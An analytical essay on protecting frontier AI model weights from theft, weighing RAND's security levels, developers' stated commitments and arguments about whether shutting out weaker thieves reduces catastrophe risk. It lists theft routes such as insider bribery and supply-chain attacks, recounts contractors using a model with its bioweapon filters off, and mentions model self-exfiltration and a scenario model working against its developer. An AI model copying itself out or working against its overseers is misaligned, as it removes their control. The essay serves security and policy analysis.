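# Reducing the number of parties able to steal a frontier AI model when states still can

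## What it means to steal a frontier model, and who could do it

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend very large sums on training such models. Each trained model is a file of numbers on computers the company controls, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The companies' security probably keeps out amateurs and ordinary professional hackers, and perhaps organised criminals, but a leading intelligence agency that made the file a priority would probably get it.

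People who study the problem disagree about the value of security that stops some thieves but not the best state hackers. Some think every thief a developer shuts out reduces the danger. Others think only the strongest rival state matters, so security which that state can defeat achieves little. Still others think several major powers should have the model anyway, because it would be worse for one power alone to have it. All three views depend on assumptions about who can steal what, which is less settled than the commonly used five-point scale may make it seem.

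### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training to improve the model's answers. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on stronger protection, wrote in *Security* that weights were massive matrices stored mainly in data centres, though some researchers at AI companies still kept copies on their own machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study of how to protect them, from the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the file for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, ran to terabytes. That size helps the defender somewhat, since so much data is hard to move unnoticed.

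RAND's researchers concentrated on weights because the computing, data and methods that make a model expensive all go into producing them. They cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Another estimate in the same study put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words). Models and prices have changed since 2024, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

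Besides the weights, according to RAND, a thief needs computers to run the model and its architecture, meaning the structure into which the weights fit. The number of computers depends on the harm the thief intends. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer could memorize it, many employees have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights. Neither requirement looks like much of an obstacle to a party that could steal the weights.

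Paying customers never get the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's systems, which run the model and return its answers, so the developer can intervene at any point. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, describes separate AI classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons, with slower checks afterwards. Thieves who run the model on their own machines avoid all these safeguards. The stolen copy still has its training to refuse harmful requests, but Thiergart pointed out that whoever holds the copy can remove that training.

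The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy, though it can cut off access to a model running on systems it controls. Anthropic did this in an incident that came to light in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking of biological requests. This was a serious lapse, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it, because nobody had taken the weights and the model was still running on systems that Anthropic could control.

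Distillation is another way to acquire some of a model's abilities without its developer's consent. A company trains its own model on the other model's answers, without needing the weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports accusations that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models; DeepSeek had not commented. RAND lists distillation among the routes of attack, although it produces a different and usually weaker model.

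Research methods are another target. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) puts a useful theft of secrets at about a kilobyte and the weights at about two terabytes. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training recipe is useful only to a party with the computing, data and engineers to carry it out, though a weaker thief could still sell it to a stronger one. Weights are closer to ready to use, so the number of parties able to steal them matters, while the number able to steal a recipe may matter less.

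Theft here means theft by people, either outsiders or insiders such as employees. A model might also copy itself out of its developer's data centre, which Dean calls self-exfiltration and forecasts separately. That is a problem of controlling the model, which counting human thieves does not help solve.

### RAND's grades of attack and defence

RAND's team interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted the ways to get at a developer's model weights into 38 types of attack in nine groups. These include social engineering (deceiving an employee), exploiting flaws in outdated software, bribery, extortion, wiretaps, attacks on suppliers, armed break-in and military takeover. The team then defined five grades of attacking operation, called operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is meant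 to stop operations of the grade with the same number. The sizes below are upper limits, so a grade includes any operation that is roughly as capable as the one described, or less capable.

| Grade of attack and matching defence | Size of operation | Typical operators | Who can still steal from a developer at this security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | Professional hackers, criminal syndicates, insiders, states |
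| OC2 / SL2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders, states |
| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their ordinary operations as well as their priority ones |
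| OC4 / SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | The most capable states, in a handful of top-priority operations |
| OC5 / SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states | In principle almost nobody; RAND judged this level unattainable in 2024 |

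The last column follows from the definitions and simplifies reality. RAND's claims weaken as the levels rise. A developer at SL3 can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can likely thwart *most* standard state operations, but RAND claims only that a developer at SL5 could plausibly say the same about top-priority ones. Dean's stricter version of the levels requires a 95 per cent chance of defeating a single attempt at theft within two months. If attempts were independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail would be 0.95ⁿ, or about 60 per cent for ten attempts and 8 per cent for fifty. Real attempts are not independent (a developer who catches one intruder usually tightens security, and several intruders may exploit the same undiscovered flaw), so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect. RAND likewise notes of its own estimates that many attempts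 together are more likely to succeed than any one of them.

The scale grades operations rather than actors, so the same actor can appear at more than one level. By RAND's definition, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they also mount the handful of OC5 operations. A skilled hacker group drops to OC2 when it attacks without a particular target. A developer that moves from SL3 to SL4 therefore shuts out states whose best effort is an OC4 operation, but the strongest states could still steal the weights by using one of their few top-priority OC5 operations. Whether they would depends on how highly they rank AI models among everything else they want to steal. Thiergart expects such models to become some of the most valuable resources on earth once they can do AI research themselves, and if so, a state would use one of those operations to steal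 a model.

It is hard to say how many parties are at each grade. The definitions give no number of states for OC4 or OC5, and the figures RAND collected measure effort, not the number of capable states. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a director of the FBI implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends about $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations. As for insiders, Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with the weights in late 2024. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number with authorised access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

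RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign government working in secret. It notes that protecting a model is much harder for a developer whose own government is willing to use its domestic powers to take it.

In a press release on the study, RAND (2024) gave an example of how widely attackers' abilities vary. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. RAND's scoring rules assume a victim with only basic security, so the example does not show how a well-defended developer would fare. The experts interviewed largely agreed about the lower grades but agreed least about SL4 and SL5, which matter most here. Their opinions on those two ranged from SL3 measures being enough against everyone to no system being able to seriously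 hinder an OC5 operation. If SL3 is enough, a developer at that level has already shut out the states and the dispute about partial protection hardly arises, but if no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, protection will always be partial.

### Thefts and leaks on the public record

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. It cited press reports on Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and on a Mistral model with performance near GPT-4's. The head of Mistral, a French company, confirmed the second leak in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have been the work of a state. In the best-known insider case at a leading AI company, which Thiergart recalls, an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design but no model weights.

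No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that none has. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions of the kind that states mount go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Whom the developers undertake to keep out

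Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which thieves its defences are not meant to stop. In May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, it introduced its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which it said was meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, quotes the exclusions, which include "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" and insiders who can request access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can devise new attacks from flaws nobody else has found. That figure is the nearest thing to a published count of potential thieves at any level of capability.

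This last exclusion puts the standard below RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. AI Lab Watch called the exclusion dubious because many outsiders can hack an insider, so a developer that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. RAND's researchers similarly wrote that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. The exclusion may therefore leave developers vulnerable to some of the criminal groups that the standard was supposed to stop. The number of such groups depends on how many employees the exclusion covers, and AI Lab Watch could say only that it likely covers a lot of them.

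In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. That promise does not by itself commit the company to protecting against the excluded parties. For more capable models, Anthropic replaced fixed lists of controls with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make about its security. It recommended security roughly at RAND's SL4 across the industry for models that could greatly help a competent team make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic said it could not commit to following these recommendations alone, but for models that could automate top teams' work, it committed to funding ambitious research into protection against the best-resourced attackers.

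That recommendation is in some tension with Anthropic's stated aim for models that automate research, which is that nobody, including groups backed by top-tier states, should become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. SL4, as RAND defines it, stops only the ordinary operations of such states. Anthropic's aim allows for exceptions, because it would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and states inside one would not have to count as threats to each other's weights. But no such regime exists among the major powers.

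The other two developers had committed to less when AI Lab Watch reviewed their policies. Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 reserved for when AI research proceeds with almost no human involvement, but it stressed that these were only recommendations. OpenAI had a "High" security standard but did not specify which attackers it should stop. AI Lab Watch judged the standard's contents to be about SL2 or slightly better.

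### Where the developers stand

No developer publishes its own RAND security level (SL), so outsiders rely on estimates. In April 2025 Dean put the leading American start-ups at SL2 for weights, mainly because so many employees had access, and thought Google might be at SL3. A month later Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were well behind. OpenAI tightened its security that summer. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the company was keeping internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval to connect, and that employees could see only the projects they were cleared for.

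The most recent estimate, reported by the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026, put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Reuters account of the story, as carried by Daily Sabah, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the rating, and neither company replied immediately.

Some of the evidence is on the record, however. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the two companies' practices, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that the developers could do a lot more and that the government should require it. The best evidence may be Anthropic's own admission, which a company would have little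 reason to invent. Gupta reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

Taken at face value, these estimates suggest a rise of about one level in twenty months, although different people made them by different methods and nobody has published an audit. News coverage of the December story tended to treat SL3 as good enough against criminals but too weak against states. It is doubtful that a developer just below SL3 is secure even against criminals, especially where insiders are involved. Reaching the next level would be a greater burden than reaching the last. Rosen listed isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which would slow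 the development of new models. AI Lab Watch argues that a company adopting these measures alone would lose ground to its competitors.

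## The case that fewer thieves means less danger

The simplest argument for partial protection is that it leaves fewer holders, meaning parties with a working copy of the weights. If every holder might cause a catastrophe, a developer that keeps its model from twelve thieves has reduced the danger even if a thirteenth steals it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a member of Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour), calls it "robustly good" to reduce the number of parties able to steal a model. The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. It is addressed to anyone who thinks the number and kind of parties with AGI might matter.

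The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harder a model's weights are to steal, the fewer parties can steal them.
2. Each party that obtains the weights adds some chance of catastrophe.
3. So shutting out a thief lowers the total chance of catastrophe, even if the most capable state still gets a copy.

The conclusion also requires that the excluded thief cannot soon get an equivalent model another way, such as from a state that stole it, and that the thief's absence does not make the remaining holders more dangerous.

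### Who is shut out when theft becomes harder

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which they called a rough research note, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) asked whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts into a single project. A merged project would have fewer security systems for attackers to break, more money to protect them and probably the help of government security agencies. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings might give attackers more ways in than the separate companies would. They could not tell whether a merger would make theft more or less likely overall.

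They were more confident about which thieves a merger would affect. If theft became harder, fewer parties could do it, but China is one of the most capable and would have an especially strong motive because it is racing the United States. They concluded that a merger was more likely to reduce proliferation, the spread of the model to further parties, than to stop China from stealing it. This was a side point in a note in which their best guess was that merging would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

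A commenter objected that making theft harder should make China less inclined to try too. The reply was that this is true, other things being equal, but that the effect on China might be weak or even reversed for three reasons. China is more competent than other thieves, so the same added difficulty discourages it less. It also has more to gain. Finally, a merger might intensify the race and reduce China's chances of reaching AGI first by its own efforts, which would give it a new reason to steal.

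Another commenter proposed comparing the two arrangements at the same level of AI capability. The model would then be equally worth stealing in both, and the merged project's better security should make theft less likely. The reply was that the merger itself would persuade China that AGI was decisive and that the United States sought to dominate. The commenter found "incentive" an odd word for that reaction, and the note now refers to China's "motivation".

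A company that improves its security without merging with anyone sends China no such signal. The only remaining reasons to doubt that better security would discourage China are its competence and how much it stands to gain. These show that China is harder to discourage than other thieves, but not that it can't be discouraged. Forcing China to use one of its few top-priority operations on a model also has some value. The case for making theft harder is therefore somewhat stronger after this exchange than it was in the original note.

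A more practical weakness of Premise 1 is that thieves can choose their target. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a critic of the note pointed out that some companies invest less in security than others, and the laxest are the easiest to rob. In the critic's made-up example, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single central project and a 33 per cent chance of robbing each of three companies. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. When several companies have similarly capable models, one company's move from RAND's second security level to its fourth does little to reduce the number of parties able to steal such a model until its closest competitors do the same.

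The number of parties able to steal a model may also change for reasons outside any developer's control. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee raises the possibility that AI will help attackers so much more than defenders that many low-skilled groups could steal from a leading company. He thinks this is very unlikely, and says he would not worry about such groups anyway because state thieves would be worse.

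### Why each holder might add danger

A thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards and also has less reason than the developer to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious actors would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now encourage companies to release models safely. This is a reason to expect a thief to be more dangerous than another legitimate company with the same model.

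Some of the danger would remain even if no thief deliberately misused the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a model with no direct use as a weapon is still dangerous to spread if it can help with AI research. More parties could then develop frontier AI, and a coordinated pause would be harder to arrange if one became necessary.

The critic of the Forethought note made a related argument, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, and one bad draw could be disastrous if destroying is easier than defending. Even if nobody is racing, a risk of, say, 5 per cent per draw makes it better to draw as few times as possible.

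One of the note's authors replied that a single responsible project might also rescue the others, by finding a reliable method of alignment and sharing it or by producing convincing evidence that standard training methods are unsafe. He expected this benefit to outweigh the risk of a bad project for the next few years, though he thought the balance could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. Later in the exchange he wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

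His reply shows that premise 2 is not true of every possible holder, but this matters less when the extra holders are thieves. A criminal syndicate with a stolen model is unlikely to produce alignment research, and if it did find something useful, it could hardly publish the result without revealing the theft.

### Adding up the chances

Suppose that *n* parties hold the model and that *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are their separate chances of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period. The chance that the first holder does *not* cause one is 1 − *p*₁. If the holders are independent of one another, multiplying all these terms gives the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, so the chance that somebody does is

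1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ).

The numbers here are invented, because nobody knows the real values. If three powerful states hold the model and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm with it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. Adding twelve other holders at 5 per cent each raises it to 49 per cent. A developer that stopped those twelve thieves but none of the three states would have removed most of the danger.

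The result is very different if the states are dangerous. At 40 per cent each, the three states alone bring the total to 78 per cent, and the twelve others raise it only to 88 per cent.

| Invented chance for each of three states | Total with the three states only | Total with twelve others at 5% each | Reduction from shutting out the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 49% | 43 points |
| 15% | 39% | 67% | 28 points |
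| 40% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |

The twelve weaker thieves are equally dangerous in every row. Shutting them out helps only if the states would not have caused a catastrophe anyway, so its value in percentage points is the chance that the states don't cause a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that at least one of the twelve does. Banerjee's reason for ignoring weaker attackers is therefore incomplete. Each state thief could be much more dangerous than each weaker thief, and the weaker thieves could still account for most of the total danger. Weaker thieves are negligible only if the states are almost certain to cause a catastrophe or the weaker thieves are very unlikely to.

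Someone could also read the bottom row more favourably. Shutting out the twelve raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 12 to 22 per cent in that row, and from 51 to 94 per cent in the top row. Both are relative increases of 85 per cent. A person who already thinks disaster likely may still find it worthwhile to nearly double the chance of escaping it.

The formula also implies that excluding half the thieves achieves less than half the benefit. In the top row, excluding six of the twelve lowers the total from 49 to 31 per cent, a fall of 18 points, and excluding the other six lowers it by another 25. The first few exclusions lower the total by less because many other holders could still cause the catastrophe.

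These examples leave out the developer, which also holds the model. Theft protection cannot remove the developer, so its chance of causing a catastrophe should be counted with that of the states. The more likely the developer is to cause a catastrophe, the less anyone gains by keeping thieves away from its model.

### The unilateralist's curse

The total danger could grow with the number of holders even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member, acting alone, can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants to act only if the action would be good overall, but estimates its value with some error. If the action is in fact harmful, one member who badly overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to contain such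 a member.

In their model, the true value of the action is *V*\*, and each of *N* agents sees *V*\* plus a random error. *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. When *V*\* is negative, an agent wrongly judges the action to be good with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), and at least one of the *N* agents does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and *V*\* is −1, so a typical error is as large as the harm. Each agent then has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the action. The chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent with three agents, about half with four and 93 per cent with fifteen.

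The formula is the same as for independent holders, except that *p* is now the probability of a misjudgement. The critic of the Forethought note drew the same distinction between the curse and the urn. Running a project with a 5 per cent risk ten times would be dangerous even if all ten developers had judged that risk correctly. The curse, by contrast, arises because people disagree about the value of an act and the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

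Someone holding a stolen model might publish the weights or let the model design its successor. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case of publication involving nuclear weapons. By their account, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed the benefit outweighed the harm of helping other countries get the bomb. The four governments' restraint could not keep the mechanism secret once a party outside government had worked it out and decided to publish.

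The curse depends on agents acting on their own estimates without considering what others know. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines what happens if they do consider it. Suppose four agents initially think an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each receives a private signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. An agent with a favourable signal should notice that its choice matters only if the other three hold back. If those three simply follow their signals, they all hold back only when all three signals are unfavourable. One favourable signal and three unfavourable ones leave a 10 per cent chance that the act is good, so the agent should hold back too.

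But if everybody reasons in this way, an agent's restraint no longer reveals anything about its signal. The post finds a stable outcome in which, with fifteen agents and the same 75 per cent accuracy, each agent with a favourable signal acts only about 15 per cent of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead is then about 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if all fifteen simply followed their signals. Adding more agents barely changes the 43 per cent figure, so careful reasoning stops the danger from growing with the number of agents but still leaves a good deal of it.

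Thieves are badly placed to reason like this, because it requires knowing roughly how many others could act, and a party that steals a model in secret may not know how many others have done the same. Secrecy also rules out the other remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose, such as sharing information or holding a majority vote. Armstrong argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that international negotiation and other institutions often keep the curse in check without anyone having to be especially rational. He makes an exception for areas where society has not yet built such protections, such as future AI, which he describes as a new, under-regulated technology with a small chance of extreme harm.

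*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects on different grounds, arguing that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress and citing people who did good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It accepts that caution is warranted for weapons technology, but says that the harms there are already widely understood and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor.

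That last point limits how much the curse adds to the case, because most thieves of a frontier model would not be trying to serve the common good. Those thieves are no safer than well-meaning ones. An earlier version of the original paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), notes that what benefits self-interested agents may harm everybody else, and that they may also overestimate the benefit to themselves. The curse is mainly a reason not to be reassured by a holder's good intentions.

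### Holders who err together or restrain one another

The formula treats each holder's conduct as independent of the others', which is doubtful when they all have the same model. In the urn argument, the critic assumed that the draws were somewhat independent, which is reasonable when separate developers train separate systems. But a thief copies an existing model, and if that model has a hidden tendency to act against its users, every copy has it. The risks from the original and the stolen copy are therefore not independent, although the copy may be more dangerous because the thief may supervise it less closely or train it further.

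The benefit of having fewer thieves depends on how the holders' failures are related. In the earlier example, twelve holders each have an invented 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 46 per cent. If at most one of them can ever fail, it is 60 per cent. If they all fail together or not at all, it is 5 per cent, and excluding eleven of them would not lower it. Reducing the number of thieves therefore helps most against dangers that come from the holders' own aims and mistakes, and least against a flaw in the model itself.

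Holders can also change one another's behaviour, so the individual chances are not fixed. Competition can raise them, because rival projects have reasons to hurry and to neglect safety, as Hadshar and Davidson point out. Deterrence can lower them. Suppose that each of three states carries a 2 per cent chance only because the other two could retaliate, and that any of them would carry 10 per cent if it alone had the model. Removing two of the three would then raise the total from 5.9 to 10 per cent. This possibility is one reason for the view that several major powers should have the model.

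Deterrence is much less plausible for non-state groups. It requires a holder that others can identify and that has something to lose, and a terrorist group with a secret copy may not meet either condition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats states and rogue actors differently for roughly this reason. It predicts a standoff between rival states that gives them an incentive to be more open about their AI projects and to accept verification, since this reduces the risk of sabotage or pre-emptive attack. It recommends several lines of defence to keep dangerous weights and the chips to run them away from rogue actors, because of the harm terrorists could do with AI.

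### Removing non-state groups and reducing the number of states

"Fewer thieves" can mean that criminals, terrorists and insiders can no longer steal the model, or that the number of states able to steal it falls from, say, twenty to three. On RAND's scale, a developer needs the third security level to shut out criminals and insiders, and the fourth to shut out most states.

The case for excluding non-state groups is stronger than the case for reducing the number of states, and most of the published support for the argument concerns these groups. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that a leading state's hackers would not want the model to reach a "street-corner terrorist" and would try to protect their copy, though they might share it with allies. That is a reason to prefer a world in which only such states can steal the model to one in which terrorists can too, but it gives little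 reason to prefer three such states to twenty. The post also concedes that excluding terrorists matters more clearly for large-scale harms than for human extinction, since a few AGI holders might be enough to cause extinction.

Excluding the less capable states reduces the danger less if they are about as careful as the strongest ones. Suppose that six of the twelve other holders are non-state groups at 5 per cent each and the other six are states at 2 per cent each, like the three strongest. The total for all fifteen holders is 39 per cent. Excluding the six groups lowers it to 17 per cent, and also excluding the six lesser states lowers it to 5.9 per cent. These numbers are again invented, and a single reckless government among the six could reverse the comparison. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists both rogue states and terrorists as likely misusers. A developer that stops at the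 third level may still lose its model to a rogue state with a competent intelligence agency.

The second step also has greater drawbacks. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that state-proof security would slow safety research in particular, because so much of that research depends on wide access to the newest models. If this makes the developer's own model more dangerous, it cancels part of the benefit of excluding more states.

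A better argument for limiting the model to a few states may be that a pause is easier to arrange among fewer holders. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, because any one party can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. If, for illustration, each holder had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them complied would be 73 per cent with three holders and 21 per cent with fifteen. States are also the holders most likely to have the computing power to continue frontier development with a stolen model, so each additional state matters more to a pause than an additional criminal group does. Reducing the number of states helps only if those that remain would want to pause.

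## The case that only the strongest rival matters

On this view, security that stops every thief except a rival great power leaves the main danger in place. The rival is the hardest party to keep out and the best able to exploit a frontier model, because it has the chips and engineers to build on what it steals. It may also be the holder least willing to pause development.

If the danger comes from a close race, it depends on the developer's lead over its nearest pursuer, whereas independent holders of the model would each add some chance of catastrophe. Suppose China would be six months behind without a theft and two months behind after one. Once China has the model, the developer leads by two months, however many criminals and weaker states it has kept out.

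### The thief with the most to gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised this worry early in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China, but he feared the theft of a later model that could do the work of AI researchers. China could use the stolen copy to automate its own AI research, and the American lead would vanish even if China's own models had been far behind. Both countries would race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because a few months' advantage might decide a war. A developer with a lead of only one to two months could not stop for six months to work on safety, as it could with a lead of one to two years.

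Aschenbrenner argued that China might win even if the two countries had equal models, because it might build data centres more quickly and take fewer precautions. He was replying to people who think the United States would stay ahead after a theft by working faster. He also cited a security expert's estimate that China would probably get the weights of an AGI if it made them its top priority, even if the companies ran a crash security programme. The expert thought that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 per cent.

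Banerjee comes closer to dismissing the weaker thieves, but his remark that low-skilled attackers don't concern him is a footnote to a post he described as hastily written. He is also comparing them with states in general, not just China. In the body of the post, he considers what each thief could do with the model, which is a better basis for ranking them. In his example, OpenAI is using an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research as much and might overtake the leader, whereas a criminal gang has no AI research to speed up. However, Banerjee also lists bioterrorism among the uses of a stolen model, and a terrorist group would not need a research programme for that.

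Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, warned in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that a thief could undermine other people's safety plans. OpenAI at the time hoped to have human-level AI systems do alignment research. Ladish pointed out that the same systems could also make AI more capable, and that a government desperate enough to steal them would be under pressure to use them for that. He expected parties willing to steal a model to be less careful with it than most. This applies to weaker thieves too, so it is more a reason to fear theft in general than to fear only the strongest state.

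He argued for aiming at SL5, RAND's highest security level, because the top states would probably put the leading AI companies near the head of their target lists. SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list. He gave the F-35 fighter as an example of what a determined state can take. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its designs, and China stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors first.

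### The theft in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagined such a theft month by month in *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. Chinese intelligence thinks it can still take the weights with help from spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that may be out of reach by then. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. Russia also tries but fails, because it started too late and has not placed spies where it needs them.

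OpenBrain detects the theft almost at once. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. In the security supplement, Dean has OpenBrain respond by raising the security of its weights to SL4, and allows about twelve months to go from SL3 to SL5.

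In the AI 2027 scenario, China is about six months behind in mid-2026 but only two months behind by August 2027. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that a new model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to stop using it. Opponents argue that a pause could give China the lead because DeepCent is so close behind. This is the situation Aschenbrenner feared, but the stolen weights are only part of the cause. China has also pooled its companies' research, and a spy at OpenBrain has been passing on design secrets, so perfect protection for the weights alone would not have preserved the whole lead.

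The scenario is a detailed guess. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that more detail makes a story less likely to come true, and that working out a specific possibility can be useful even if it is unlikely. The prediction of theft has some independent support, since security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. These are still opinions, from people who chose to attend workshops on AI security.

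AI Futures Project later graded its own scenario's forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the things it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These results don't test the forecast of theft, which the scenario places in 2027. The group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, again has China steal Agent-2, but that repeats the assumption without adding evidence.

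*AI 2027* put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but when AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions, it found that the real gap between the top companies was more like zero to two months. China could therefore steal a model from the least secure of them and lose little, even if another had reached SL5.

### What the highest level would cost

If only China matters and only SL5 stops it, spending on SL3 or SL4 achieves very little. It could even do harm, because security slows research. Suppose some measures slow a developer by 10 per cent for a year, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress, and that a theft by China would shorten its lead by four months. To break even on lead alone, the measures must reduce the chance of that theft by 30 percentage points, since 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Measures that stop criminals but barely hinder China would not reduce it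 by that much.

The 10 per cent figure is Aschenbrenner's, and he used it as an illustration. He told people who thought strict security too slow that America would do better to keep 90 per cent of its research speed as a national advantage than to have everything stolen. That is a good argument for security that stops China, but a poor one for security that slows research by the same 10 per cent and fails, which is what supporters of partial protection have to defend. He also argued that tightening security gradually would slow research less than an emergency crackdown just before superintelligence.

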